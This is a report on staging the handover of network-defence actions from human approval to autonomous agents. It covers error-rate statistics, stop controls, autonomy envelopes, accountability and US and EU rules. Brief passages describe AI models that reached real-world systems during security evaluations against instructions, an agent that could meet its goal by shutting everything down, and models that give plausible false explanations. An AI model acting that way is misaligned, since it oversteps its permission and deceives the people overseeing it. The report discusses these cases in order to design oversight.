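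Training was only part of the cause. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported on an Army briefing that found electronic means of identifying aircraft unreliable. Better training might have prevented the mistaken order, but it could not have fixed that equipment. Automatic mode also gave crews few chances to influence what the system did.

### What the Army changed afterwards

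The Army moved partway back to in-the-loop control. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot fires. A 2004 Defense Science Board report had recommended a more "man-in-the-loop" approach and training with "unbriefed surprises". The Air Force, which controlled Patriot in the field, went further after the second loss and forbade crews to fire without its specific permission. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive before anyone can give permission.

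Training proved harder to change. In 2005 and 2006, Hawley and Mares watched a unit prepare for a test of new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events but didn't reach the performance objectives. Hawley's team then tested deliberate practice with soldiers from a working unit, using expert instructors and exercises to build judgement. The results were positive on every criterion, although the article gives no figures. Units later bought extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important.

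By 2017, trainees were practising incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the system's identifications. But training was still not much longer than before, and crews in operational tests still made similar mistakes, especially when events did not go as expected. Hawley and Mares had warned that copying the 2003 incidents into exercises would not be enough, because the next surprise would be different. After the cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy concluded from more than ten years of research that crews had to practise as teams and learn to adapt to ambiguous situations.

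In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 Patriot soldiers to rank eight problems in supervision from 1 to 8, with 8 the most damaging. An incomplete understanding of how the system works had the highest average, 6.9. Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically averaged only 3.0, because most of the soldiers believed their training had dealt with it. The specialists who knew the system best seemed more worried about uncritical acceptance than the other soldiers were, though the groups were too small to compare reliably.

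The soldiers had learned much of what they knew by studying the system themselves on deployment. The researchers proposed seven changes, including teaching why the system behaves as it does, letting crew members learn each other's jobs before deployment, and scoring supervision separately from whether the right target was hit. They tested none of these. They also thought vigilance was hard to teach at home, because crews on deployment may watch the system for 12 to 24 hours and training sessions are much shorter.

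Hawley came to doubt that training could fully solve the problem, and said it was unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. Hawley still supported automatic fire against mass missile attacks, where people would be too slow. The claim that an inadequately trained crew leaves "a de facto fully automated system" also applies to a security centre whose night analyst can stop the system but would not know when to do so.

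### How far the comparison goes

Many mistakes by an autonomous cyber system can be undone, unlike a Patriot crew's missile strike on an aircraft. An analyst can reconnect a laptop that the system disconnected by mistake, for example, so a supervisor can learn from such errors on the job. The comparison with Patriot is closest for actions such as shutting down a hospital server, where the harm may be permanent.

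Practice is also easier to arrange in cyber defence. American Patriot units fired in 11 engagements in the whole invasion, while a security centre may receive a thousand alarms a day. A cyber range can run the same agent that guards the live network against the same malicious software. Hawley thought it was difficult to prepare crews for extreme situations in simulators. This is also true of ranges, because somebody has to think of the situation first. Ranges are also poor at imitating thousands of employees doing odd but harmless things.

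In other respects, the cyber supervisor has the harder job. Patriot has had the same basic purpose since the 1980s, but a security agent may behave differently after next week's update. An intruder may also study the agent and the people watching it, whereas the 2003 losses resulted from interference and misidentification that no enemy was trying to cause. Security centres therefore need to change their exercises more often than Patriot's were changed.

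### Where the next supervisors come from

Hawley estimates that it takes several years of full-time work just to become a competent Patriot operator, and complains that the Army reassigns people before they reach that point. Among the soldiers Drzymala and colleagues interviewed, operators averaged 2.9 years of experience and trainers averaged 13. Beginners at security centres have traditionally become experts by sorting alerts, but software is now taking over that work.

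*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the US Army's Task Force Lexington has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, with AI agents in every role, including network analyst. This is only a plan, and it does not show that the Army has stopped training human analysts. SimSpace states that hiring for entry-level alert sorting has slowed but gives no figures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

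A shortage could take years to appear. Suppose a centre has six supervisors and loses one a year. It hires two juniors a year, and half of them become supervisors after four years, which exactly replaces the losses. The centre then installs an agent and cuts hiring to one junior every two years. It still has six supervisors four years later, because juniors hired before the cut are still becoming supervisors. Over the next four years it loses four supervisors and gains one, which leaves three. Training replacements would then take another four years. The centre may need fewer supervisors if the agents improve enough, but it has to predict that when it cuts hiring.

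Most of the Defense Science Board's proposals concern people who already have some expertise. It wanted special career tracks and higher pay for autonomy specialists, months-long staff exchanges with companies, and annual training in industry for some reservists. These measures might help retain experts, which Meissner and Wells also expected to be difficult, but they do not give beginners practice in sorting alerts. SimSpace points to new jobs, such as writing tests for agents and validating their decisions. These could become the new entry-level work if the people doing them investigate cases themselves, but that is less plausible if they only approve the agent's conclusions.

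Old cases can provide some of the missing practice. Their outcomes are often known, so trainees can check their judgements, and instructors can include far more attacks than trainees would see in a normal week. Some sessions should still contain very few attacks, or trainees will learn to expect them far more often than they occur.

Juniors could also check the alarms the agent handled alone. In the earlier example, two random checks a day turned up a real attack about every five weeks. At ten minutes per alarm, a junior could check 48 a day and would see a real attack about every day and a half. To get the practice, the junior would have to reach a verdict before seeing the agent's, and an experienced analyst would have to recheck some of the results. Besides training the junior, the checks would give the firm a much better estimate of what its agent misses.

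A firm that trained juniors to become supervisors would still be paying for work that the agent was meant to make unnecessary, and the juniors could then leave for a competitor that spent nothing on training. Each firm therefore has a reason to let others train the supervisors it will later need.

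## Designing a staged move to on-the-loop control

A firm can hand over one action at a time and give the system more freedom as evidence accumulates, rather than choosing between approving every action and approving none. Most of the people consulted for a 2023 report by CSET and the Alan Turing Institute thought partial autonomy would have to come before full autonomy.

The table shows one action, isolating a computer from the network, at each of five stages. In the first, shadow mode, the system only records what it would have done.

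| Stage | Who isolates the computer | Evidence for moving on | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Analysts, without seeing the system's choices | Its choices would have done little harm and would have caught most of the computers that analysts isolated | Harmful choices, which the developers have to correct |
| Recommendation | An analyst, by hand, after reading the proposal | Analysts reject most planted bad proposals and can explain why | Analysts accept planted faults or cannot follow the reasons |
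| Action after approval | The system, once an analyst agrees | Isolation and release work on every kind of computer, and there have been enough clean actions | A computer that nobody can release, or a run of bad proposals |
| Action with a veto window | The system, unless an analyst stops it within a set time | Analysts stop planted errors in time, or errors are so rare and reversible that the window adds little | A harmful isolation, or a sudden rise in isolations |
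| Action with a later report | The system | This is the last stage, but random checks continue | Too many harmful errors, a new software version or an untested network |

The firm gives up in-the-loop control when it replaces approval with a veto window. It should never make that change for some actions, such as taking a hospital server offline.

### What the firm learns at each stage

In shadow mode, the system records which computers it would isolate but doesn't act, and analysts go on isolating computers themselves. Because they don't see the system's choices, their decisions provide an independent comparison. The firm should count disagreements in both directions, meaning healthy computers the system would have isolated and infected ones it would have left alone. These counts don't show how much disruption the system would have caused. If it would have isolated the laptop that runs the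 warehouse's label printer, the warehouse has no outage to report, so someone who knows the business has to check a sample of the choices.

Testing in simulation can't replace running the system in shadow mode on the real network. Lohn, Knack and colleagues reported in 2023 that when QinetiQ moved its best agent from a simulated military network to a more realistic one, it found mismatches in how the two were set up. They add that agents trained for one scenario struggle when attackers change tactics or the simulated network changes slightly. A firm that buys another company should therefore start the system again in shadow mode on the acquired network, even if it keeps its autonomy on the original one.

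The recommendation stage tests the analysts as much as the system. Ghanem points out that someone who never overrules a system with a known error rate is not reviewing it, even if the procedures require review. If analysts accept most of the planted faults, their approvals at the next stage will be weak evidence.

Once the system isolates computers itself, the firm can find out whether isolation and release work in practice. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026), a practitioner's guide to Microsoft's security product Defender, lists several ways they can fail. A laptop that sends all its traffic through a VPN, an encrypted connection to the office, may lose contact with Defender once isolated and never receive the remote command to release it. If a laptop is switched off when Defender tries to isolate it, Defender keeps trying for up to three days, so an alert on Friday night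 could cut a clerk off on Monday morning. Ghanem would let a system isolate a production machine without approval only if the firm has tested its automatic restoration.

The right length for a veto window depends on how fast attackers move and how fast analysts read. Microsoft describes an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company, in which Defender isolated a computer 128 seconds after the first alert, including 102 seconds to reach a decision. A 60-second window would have lengthened the total to 188 seconds, which would seldom matter against criminal groups that take 29 minutes on average to spread. But the window is useful only if analysts stop bad isolations within it. If they miss most of the bad isolations planted as tests, the window adds delay with little benefit, and the firm should either return to requiring approval or, if the remaining errors are rare and easy to reverse, drop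 the window.

Many of Microsoft's customers have already made a version of this move. Defender originally waited for approval before it removed malicious files. Microsoft then improved its detection and added a way to undo removals, according to a post on a company blog, *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021). In February 2021 it switched customers who had signed up for previews to automatic removal by default, though they could switch back. Microsoft's product guide, *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, lists both settings and recommends full automation.

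The post's main evidence was that organisations on full automation had 40% more confirmed malware removed than the others. This figure leaves out how often Defender removed something harmless. The organisations had also chosen their own settings, so those on full automation may have had more malware to remove. A customer that accepted the new default skipped the earlier stages on its own network and relied on Microsoft's experience elsewhere.

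### How many clean actions are enough

If the firm wants to show that fewer than one isolation in 1,000 does serious harm, such as stopping a payroll run, it has to define serious harm before it starts counting. Otherwise, people will argue over each case.

If the true rate of harmful errors is q, the chance of n independent isolations with no harmful error is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

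(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small q, ln(1 − q) is close to −q, so

q ≈ 3/n

To bring the bound down to 0.1%, the firm needs 3/0.001 = 3,000 clean isolations, which takes 60 days at 50 a day. If it sees any harmful errors, it needs more.

| Harmful errors seen | 95% upper bound | Isolations needed for 0.1% | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
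| 0 | 3.00/n | 3,000 | 60 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 4,740 | 95 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 6,300 | 126 |

A firm that sees an error on day 50 should not restart its count of 60 clean days unless the developers have fixed the fault, because even a mediocre system will eventually have a long clean run. After a fix, the firm is testing a new version and cannot use the earlier results.

The test is hard to pass. A system that does serious harm in an average of one isolation in 1,000 has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a harmful error. A system with one-tenth that error rate still fails about a quarter of the time. Errors may still not be negligible after a system passes, since a rate of 0.1% at 50 isolations a day comes to about 18 harmful errors a year.

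Most firms isolate far fewer than 50 computers a day. At five a day the test takes 600 days, and at two a week it takes 29 years. A vendor can collect the data much faster by counting isolations across all its customers. Microsoft reports that the detectors behind Defender's containment actions are right at least 99% of the time in production. At 50 isolations a day, that standard would allow a wrong one every two days. It is looser than 0.1%, but the two figures measure different things, because isolating a healthy laptop is usually a nuisance rather than a serious harm. More importantly, as trackr.live points out, a firm cannot use Microsoft's figure to work out how often Defender will be wrong on its own network.

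The firm also needs a rule for when to return the system to closer human control. If a single harmful error is enough, a system with an acceptable error rate of 0.1% will lose its autonomy about every 20 days, the time it takes to make 1,000 isolations. If the limit is instead four harmful errors in 20 days, that system has about a 2% chance of reaching it in any such period, while one whose error rate has risen tenfold has a 99% chance. The firm should still investigate every harmful error, and for a more dangerous action it may prefer to withdraw autonomy after the first.

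### What spoils the count

The formula assumes that actions are independent, but isolations often come in groups. If 3,000 isolations came from 200 incidents with 15 computers in each, the system may have made only 200 separate decisions. The upper bound is then 3/200, or 1.5% of incidents, and a single wrong decision could isolate 15 healthy computers.

The count also includes unnoticed errors as successes. If reviewers notice 70% of harmful errors, the firm needs about 4,300 clean isolations instead of 3,000, or 86 days instead of 60. The firm can estimate the share that reviewers notice by planting faults, though the estimate may be too high.

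Software updates cause a more basic problem. If the vendor updates the system every 30 days, each version performs only 1,500 isolations, so the firm can never get the bound for one version below 0.2%. Combining results from several versions works only if the updates changed nothing important. Ghanem wants firms to repeat such measurements after every change of model or vendor. Systems that learn while in use change even without an update, and the Defense Science Board warned that they would outgrow their original tests.

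Analysts can save time by running the new version on recorded cases. If the old and new versions make the same choice in 2,988 of 3,000 cases, analysts can examine the other 12 in a morning. This would catch many accidental changes, but not a fault that appears only in circumstances the recordings don't cover.

Attackers can deliberately make a system's good record a poor guide to how it will perform. *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026) describes how an attacker could trigger a defensive system's high-confidence detections so that it disables a company's access to its own systems. A record of three thousand clean isolations doesn't show that the system would withstand this attack if no attacker tried it during the test. The record also omits attacks the system missed, so the firm still needs to check a random sample of dismissed alarms.

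### Four clean releases before a mass crash

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers an update to help its software recognise some new attack techniques, and the update crashed their Windows computers. It was a fast, automatic change to a great many machines, made for security, though it was not an AI agent and did not isolate anything.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied on an earlier stress test, an automatic validator and the success of four previous updates of the same type when it released the faulty July 2024 update. Four successful releases are very little evidence that the next one will work. The exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate after four releases without a failure is 53% (the 3/n shortcut is inaccurate for so few releases).

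A longer record of releases like the first four would not have revealed the fault, because none of them triggered it. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that this type of update defined 21 fields, while the software on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. All the earlier tests and releases accepted anything in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The July update required a particular value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

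CrowdStrike released new versions of its main software in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It did not apply these precautions to the rapid updates, which were designed to keep up with attackers. The company withdrew the faulty update after 78 minutes, but that did not repair the computers that had already crashed. About 99% of its Windows sensors were back online ten days later.

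CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small group of machines first and then to progressively larger groups, pausing at each step to check for problems. This should work well against a fault that crashes nearly every machine within minutes, but less well against rare faults. An error that affects one computer in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100. Staging also leaves the remaining customers without the new protection for longer, which matters if attackers are already using the technique it guards against.

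### Turning four properties into features

The Defense Science Board's 2016 study listed low observability, predictability, directability and auditability among the barriers to trusting autonomous systems. The 2023 report has a similar list, based on 23 expert interviews, which leaves out predictability but adds that systems must adapt to new threats, resist theft and tampering, and work on networks that differ from the ones used in training. Predictability may be harder to demand of the learning agents covered in that report, because they can adopt tactics people do not understand. The board's four properties could translate into the following features for a system that isolates computers.

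| Property | What it means | Feature | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observability | People can see what the system is doing and with what effect | A live list of isolated computers, with the reason and end time for each | Ask an analyst which computers are isolated and why |
| Predictability | People can tell what it is about to do | A notice of each intended action, and fixed limits on rate and scope | Ask analysts to predict its next actions |
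| Directability | People can correct or stop it in time | A veto, a stop control and an undo command | Time a drill |
| Auditability | A permanent, understandable record explains its decisions | A log that the system can add to but not alter | Reconstruct an old incident from the log alone |

A notice of intention has to be specific enough for someone to object to it. A good notice would name the clerk's laptop, say that it is sending data to an unknown address, and state when its isolation will start and end. "Responding to suspicious activity" is too vague to be useful. The firm should not rely on notices alone, because a language model can give a convincing reason that is false.

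Limits on rate and scope work even when an agent's reasoning is wrong, if separate software enforces them. Lohn and colleagues give the example of an agent whose only goal is to keep malware off every system, which it could achieve by switching every system off. With a limit of 20 isolations an hour, the same agent would do much less damage before somebody noticed. When the agent reaches the limit, it should call a person who has the authority to raise the limit, in case the outbreak is real.

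Defender limits automatic isolation by type of machine, applying it only to employees' workstations. On critical machines, such as the servers that handle logins, it blocks particular kinds of traffic and leaves essential functions running. Customers can also exempt individual computers and accounts from automatic action, although Microsoft advises against this because it weakens protection. An exempt computer is an attractive place for an intruder to hide, so an alarm there should at least go to a person immediately.

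The board wanted the log to be "immutable", partly for investigations after something goes wrong. On a network with an intruder in it, the log has to be stored where neither the intruder nor the system can change it. The system also has to save the evidence it used, its software version and the limits in force at the time. If it records only the command to isolate a laptop, investigators can't tell from the log why it did so, and the data that prompted the command may be gone by morning.

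### Why stopping or undoing can do harm

Suppose that by twenty past two in the payroll case the system has isolated the clerk's laptop, disabled the account and blocked the outside address. A manager, woken by a complaint, presses a button that reverses everything. If the attack was real, the intruder regains access to all three. Stopping the system partway through its response could be just as bad. If it has changed the account's password but has not yet ended the open sessions, the clerk is locked out while the intruder stays logged in.

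The firm therefore needs separate controls. One should stop new actions but keep existing blocks, after first finishing or reversing any action already under way. Another should release a single computer. A third should release everything, but only with a second person's agreement, because an intruder who reached it could switch off the defence at once. For the same reason, none of these controls should depend on the ordinary administrator accounts, which the intruder may have stolen.

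A time limit is another way to undo an automatic action. Microsoft began testing automatic isolation in May 2026, and iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint* reports that the isolation lifts by itself after a set period. This prevents an employee from staying cut off because everybody has forgotten their laptop. But if the limit were six hours, an infected laptop isolated at 2:10 a.m. would rejoin the network at 8:10 a.m., even if nobody had examined it. Warning the day shift before the isolation ends would reduce this risk.

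Stop controls can also be faulty. On 5 December 2025, engineers at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, were gradually releasing a change to guard customers against a newly disclosed flaw. An internal testing tool did not work with the change, so they turned the tool off with a "killswitch" designed to disable malfunctioning rules quickly. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the killswitch reached the whole network within seconds and triggered an old programming error. For about 25 minutes, the error affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web requests Cloudflare handled.

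The engineers had followed the standard procedure, and the killswitch had worked in earlier incidents, but nobody had used it on this type of rule. As with CrowdStrike's update, past successes did not show that the untried case would work. A firm should therefore test its stop control on every kind of action the system can take, including actions that are half complete.

Cloudflare has since begun releasing most configuration changes gradually, while software watches for problems and automatically reverses changes that cause them. If a new configuration is unreadable, the network tries to keep using the last one that worked. Cloudflare also protects its own systems with its own products, so an outage could cut engineers off from the tools they needed to repair it. It built backup access for 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 people in April 2026. A security centre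 could have the same problem if its analysts have to reach the stop control through the network that the system is isolating.

### Systems that already act without approval

Three kinds of automatic defence have reached different stages, largely because their mistakes have different costs.

| System | Current stage | Time available for a decision | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic floods | Action with a later report | Usually under ten minutes | Some genuine visitors cannot reach a site |
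| Containing accounts and computers | Action with a later report | Minutes to hours | An employee cannot work until somebody reverses it |
| Patching software with AI | Recommendation or approval in most cases | Often hours or more | The software breaks, or the flaw remains |

In a flood, attackers use many machines to send a website more traffic than it can handle. Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million such attacks on its network between July and September 2026, or one every 0.44 seconds, not including floods of web requests. It blocked them without human intervention, and 96% ended in less than ten minutes. People could not approve each block at that pace, and a block is easy to lift. A few floods last long enough for people to adjust the response. The longest from one family of hijacked devices lasted almost 50 hours. Cloudflare does not report how much genuine traffic it blocked by mistake,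 so its figures show that automatic blocking is necessary but not how accurate it is.

Microsoft's process for account and computer containment resembles the staged approach. The company runs new detectors in an "audit mode" before releasing them gradually, and security teams can undo every action. Microsoft also requires high confidence before acting, which can delay containment. Microsoft (2026) describes a ransomware attack in which Defender raised alerts on the first day, while the intruder was mapping the network. Defender contained five accounts on the second day and blocked thousands of login attempts, but by then the intruder had already obtained several powerful accounts and created new ones as a way back in. Acting on the first day's alerts might have prevented this, but administrators doing their jobs may trigger similar alerts on other networks.

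The QNET case also needs some caution, because Microsoft chose it to advertise a new feature and counted the 128 seconds from the first alert. That alert came at 09:23, but one of Microsoft's two timelines has the employee opening the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, so the intruder may have had most of an hour before the 128 seconds began. The incident shows that automatic isolation can work quickly, but one success can't be used to estimate how often it goes wrong.

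AI-written patches are at an earlier stage of this move, and outside DARPA's 2025 contest maintainers could still review them. Ghanem would let a system install its own patches under on-the-loop control if each patch first passes a fixed set of tests and the system starts with a small group of machines and can reverse the change automatically. Without those tests and automatic reversal, a person should approve each patch. Requiring fixed tests is sensible because a second AI model checking the patch may miss the same errors as the model that wrote it. But a patch can pass every test and still break a function that nobody tested.

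The 2023 report found that nobody had yet deployed an autonomous cyber defence system operationally. Automatic blocking was already common, but the report covered only agents that compose their own plan from many possible actions. Flood blocking and account containment use a short list of known actions, which makes it much easier to count errors and test the undo command. A firm that deploys a more general agent would need separate evidence for each kind of action, and for combinations that might do harm even when each action is safe alone.

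### Failures with live access

Automation can fail badly without being general or intelligent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes an outage at Amazon's cloud business that began late on 19 October 2025 and lasted more than 14 hours. The cause was in software that managed the address records for a database service. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's explanation that this software had a race condition, a fault that appears only when processes run in a particular order and so can stay hidden through thousands of successful actions.

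AWS switched the automation off worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protection against incorrect changes. In the five-stage scheme, this returned the software to a point before shadow mode. A firm can do this only if its staff can still do the work by hand.

AWS also planned a "velocity control" for its load balancers, to limit how much capacity they can remove when machines appear unhealthy. A cap on isolations per hour serves the same purpose, since in both cases a single bad signal could cause software to disconnect hundreds of machines by mistake.

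AI agents may also find actions nobody listed, as models did when they reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. A written instruction to stay within the test would not have reliably stopped them. Firms can instead withhold the passwords and network connections that an agent does not need. Ghanem describes a similar remedy for agent platforms, which separates test and live environments and guarantees that people can reverse changes.

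Reversing an agent's work may be harder than reversing an isolation. Faye (2026), in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan*, reports on a study of 25 technology and security leaders, 11 of whom admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what an agent had done across their systems. Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo the changes it has already made to records and transactions, and other software may have acted on those changes.

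Nineteen of the 25 had agents in production, and none of them let an agent take a high-risk action without human involvement. But only four of the 25 had rehearsed an incident involving AI. The sample is small, and the study covers business agents in general, not only cyber defence. Still, firms that require approval need a tested way to recover, because people sometimes approve the wrong action. A firm could rehearse recovery while every action still needs approval. It could have an agent make a harmful change to a copy of the payroll system, then time how long staff take to find and reverse all the effects.

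## Who authorises and answers for the system's actions

When an analyst at a firm approves taking a payroll server offline, the firm knows who authorised the action. Once the firm lets the system act without approval for each action, the authority comes from a pre-authorisation, which is permission that somebody gave in advance, perhaps months earlier, for a class of actions. A person still decides what the system may do, but has to judge cases that have not happened yet.

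### Permission given in advance

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026), a policy paper from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, proposes that operators write each permission down as an "autonomy envelope". The envelope lists the actions the system may take, the equipment it must never alter, how long it may act before a person has to renew its authority, and what it should do if its sensors fail or its confidence drops. For the payroll firm, an envelope might let the system isolate up to 20 office laptops an hour, for at most six hours, and forbid it to alter the payroll server. If its sensors failed, the system would keep existing blocks in place and start no new ones.

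The envelope comes with an escalation rule. The system must call a person, or switch to more limited powers, if

t > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

Here t is presumably the time the system has been acting alone, and externality is the effect on outsiders. T and the three τ values are limits that people set beforehand, and the system must ask a human if it breaches any one of them. Suppose the confidence limit is 0.9 and the risk limit is 0.5. A system that is 99% sure a server is under attack, but rates the risk of acting at 0.8, still has to ask. In the formula that Mohsin and colleagues proposed, by contrast, enough trust could cancel out any risk.

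Choosing the limits is the hard part, and the paper gives no values or test results. It also lists deception, such as luring an intruder with fake data, both as an action a system may take automatically and as one that requires escalation. People who write real permissions will make similar mistakes, and software may resolve such contradictions in a way nobody intended.

Permissions also go out of date, as when a firm approves a script in March and installs a new server in July. The firm can give each permission an expiry date and cancel it early if the network or the software changes. The people who sign a permission also need authority over whatever might break. A head of security can accept the risk of locking out a clerk, but the finance director should decide whether to risk paying staff late.

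### Whether anybody is responsible

Suppose the system acts within its permission, wrongly shuts down the payroll server, and makes the firm pay 900 people late. One line of argument concludes that nobody is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias made an influential version of it in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which concerned machines that learn. Applied to the payroll server, it runs as follows:

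1. People are responsible for an action only if they could control it and foresee it.
2. The analyst on duty did not choose the action and had no time to stop it.
3. The managers who set the limits and the developers who built the system could not predict what it would do in this case.
4. Software cannot be responsible for anything.
5. Therefore nobody is responsible.

The usual reply is that the first premise is too strict, and that responsibility passes to the people who set the limits. A haulage firm that sends out lorries with untested brakes is responsible for the resulting crash, even though nobody could have predicted which lorry would crash or where. Similarly, the managers could foresee that the system would sometimes shut down the wrong server, even if they could not foresee this shutdown. Electricity grids have long relied on protection relays, which disconnect faulty equipment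 without anyone approving each disconnection. If a badly set relay blacks out a town, investigators can still ask who set it.

This reply is weaker for a system that chooses its own actions, because nobody can predict its behaviour from its settings as an engineer can with a relay. If the firm tested the system carefully and it then did something no reasonable person would have expected, there may be nobody to blame. The firm may still owe its staff an explanation and compensation, neither of which depends on finding someone at fault. So even if the argument shows that some harms are nobody's fault, someone may have to answer for them.

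Yazdinejad and colleagues make the weaker but more defensible prediction that responsibility will spread across designers, vendors, operators and owners. Regulators who ask who cut off part of a network may therefore find that no person acted at that moment. The vendor can blame the customer's settings, the customer can blame the vendor's detector, and both may be partly right. A firm can reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand who answers for which decision.

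| Decision | Who makes it | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| How the detector works | The vendor | Known faults and error rates that it did not disclose |
| Which actions need no approval | The head of security | Limits too loose for the evidence available |
| Which machines the system may never touch | The managers who depend on them | A list that leaves out the payroll server |
| How many alerts one analyst covers | The centre's manager | Calls that nobody had time to answer |
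| Whether to stop an action | The analyst on duty | Only what the analyst could see, understand and stop |

Firms may be tempted to put far more in the last row. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for an automated system's failure, even if that person had little control over it, and so protect the technology and its makers. The name comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

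When an analyst has five seconds to veto an action, the log will record that the analyst was on duty and did not object. That looks like a decision, even if the analyst was reading another alert. If the firm has tested its analysts with planted faults and found that they stop only one bad action in ten, it already knows that the veto window is not much of a safeguard. Whoever kept relying on the window should then answer for the bad actions that analysts miss.

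People who must approve a system's actions can still be blamed for them unfairly. Microsoft's "digital escorts" would have been easy to blame if a change they did not understand had done harm. Approval makes it clear who authorised an action, but holding that person responsible is fair only if they had the time, knowledge and authority to refuse.

### The American directive and its cyber exclusion

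The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American policy on autonomous weapons, but it does not apply to cyber systems. It replaced a 2012 version and defines three classes of weapon system by what the operator does.

| Class | The operator's part | Closest arrangement | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or specific group of targets | In-the-loop control | Not required |
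| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage | Supervision by veto | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Autonomous | Activates the weapon, which can then select and attack targets by itself | Out-of-the-loop control, if nobody can intervene | Required, with few exceptions |

Supervised weapons are formally a subset of autonomous weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon can still do much by itself. For example, a homing missile that finds its own way to an aircraft is semi-autonomous if an operator chose that aircraft or the particular flight it belongs to, but not if the operator chose only a model of aircraft.

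The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require them to approve every attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article by the Washington think tank CSIS from before the 2023 revision, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in Pentagon policy. Under the revised directive, a weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must also break off or get further input from an operator.

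For weapons that need senior review, three top officials must approve the project before formal development, and three must approve it again before it goes into use. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the expected enemy countermeasures requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases or crewed vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, in attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The case for automatic containment on a network uses the same reasoning.

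But the directive excludes all "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The exclusion covers both an agent that isolates the Army's own laptops and one that attacks a foreign power station. Both remain subject to other law, including the law of war where it applies, but the directive does not require officials to review them at those two stages.

Deleting the exclusion might change less than expected, because the directive also exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some jammers do. An agent that wipes a server might qualify for that exemption, although one that could kill patients by disabling a hospital presumably would not. A useful rule for cyber operations would therefore have to cover the effects on people who depend on the equipment.

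More recent American policy promotes agents without settling who authorises what they do. Just Security quotes a US strategy that pledges to adopt agentic AI quickly, in ways that "securely scale network defense and disruption". It interprets this as a shift towards using autonomous agents for offence as well as defence. The pledge groups the two together, although a mistake in defence mostly harms the agent's owner, while one in disruption harms somebody else.

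### What the European AI Act requires

Europe's AI Act has a detailed article on human oversight, but most systems that defend networks fall outside it. Article 14 applies only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and it requires them to be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to INNOQ's *Article 14*. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse what it does, and to stop it so that it halts "in a safe state", in the version on activeMind.legal. The safe-state condition is sensible for a security system, because stopping one halfway through a response can do harm.

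Supervision by veto can satisfy these requirements, since the article does not generally require anyone to approve each action. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a 2025 law article, argues that this duty falls mainly on the companies that provide the systems and will be hard to enforce, and that the Act does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. The 2010 review of complacency, which found training and instructions ineffective, supports that criticism. A provider could comply by warning analysts about the bias, even if the customer gives each analyst forty alerts to clear.

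Whether a defensive system is high-risk depends largely on whether it counts as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure. A recital of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, summarises the Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for comment until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The infrastructure must be digital or concern road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, and a government must have designated its operator as a "critical entity".

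The European Commission gives two examples from electricity grids that show how fine the distinction can be. An AI system that monitors the grid's network traffic for cybersecurity is not high-risk, but one that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data to support decisions about matters such as shutdown procedures is high-risk.

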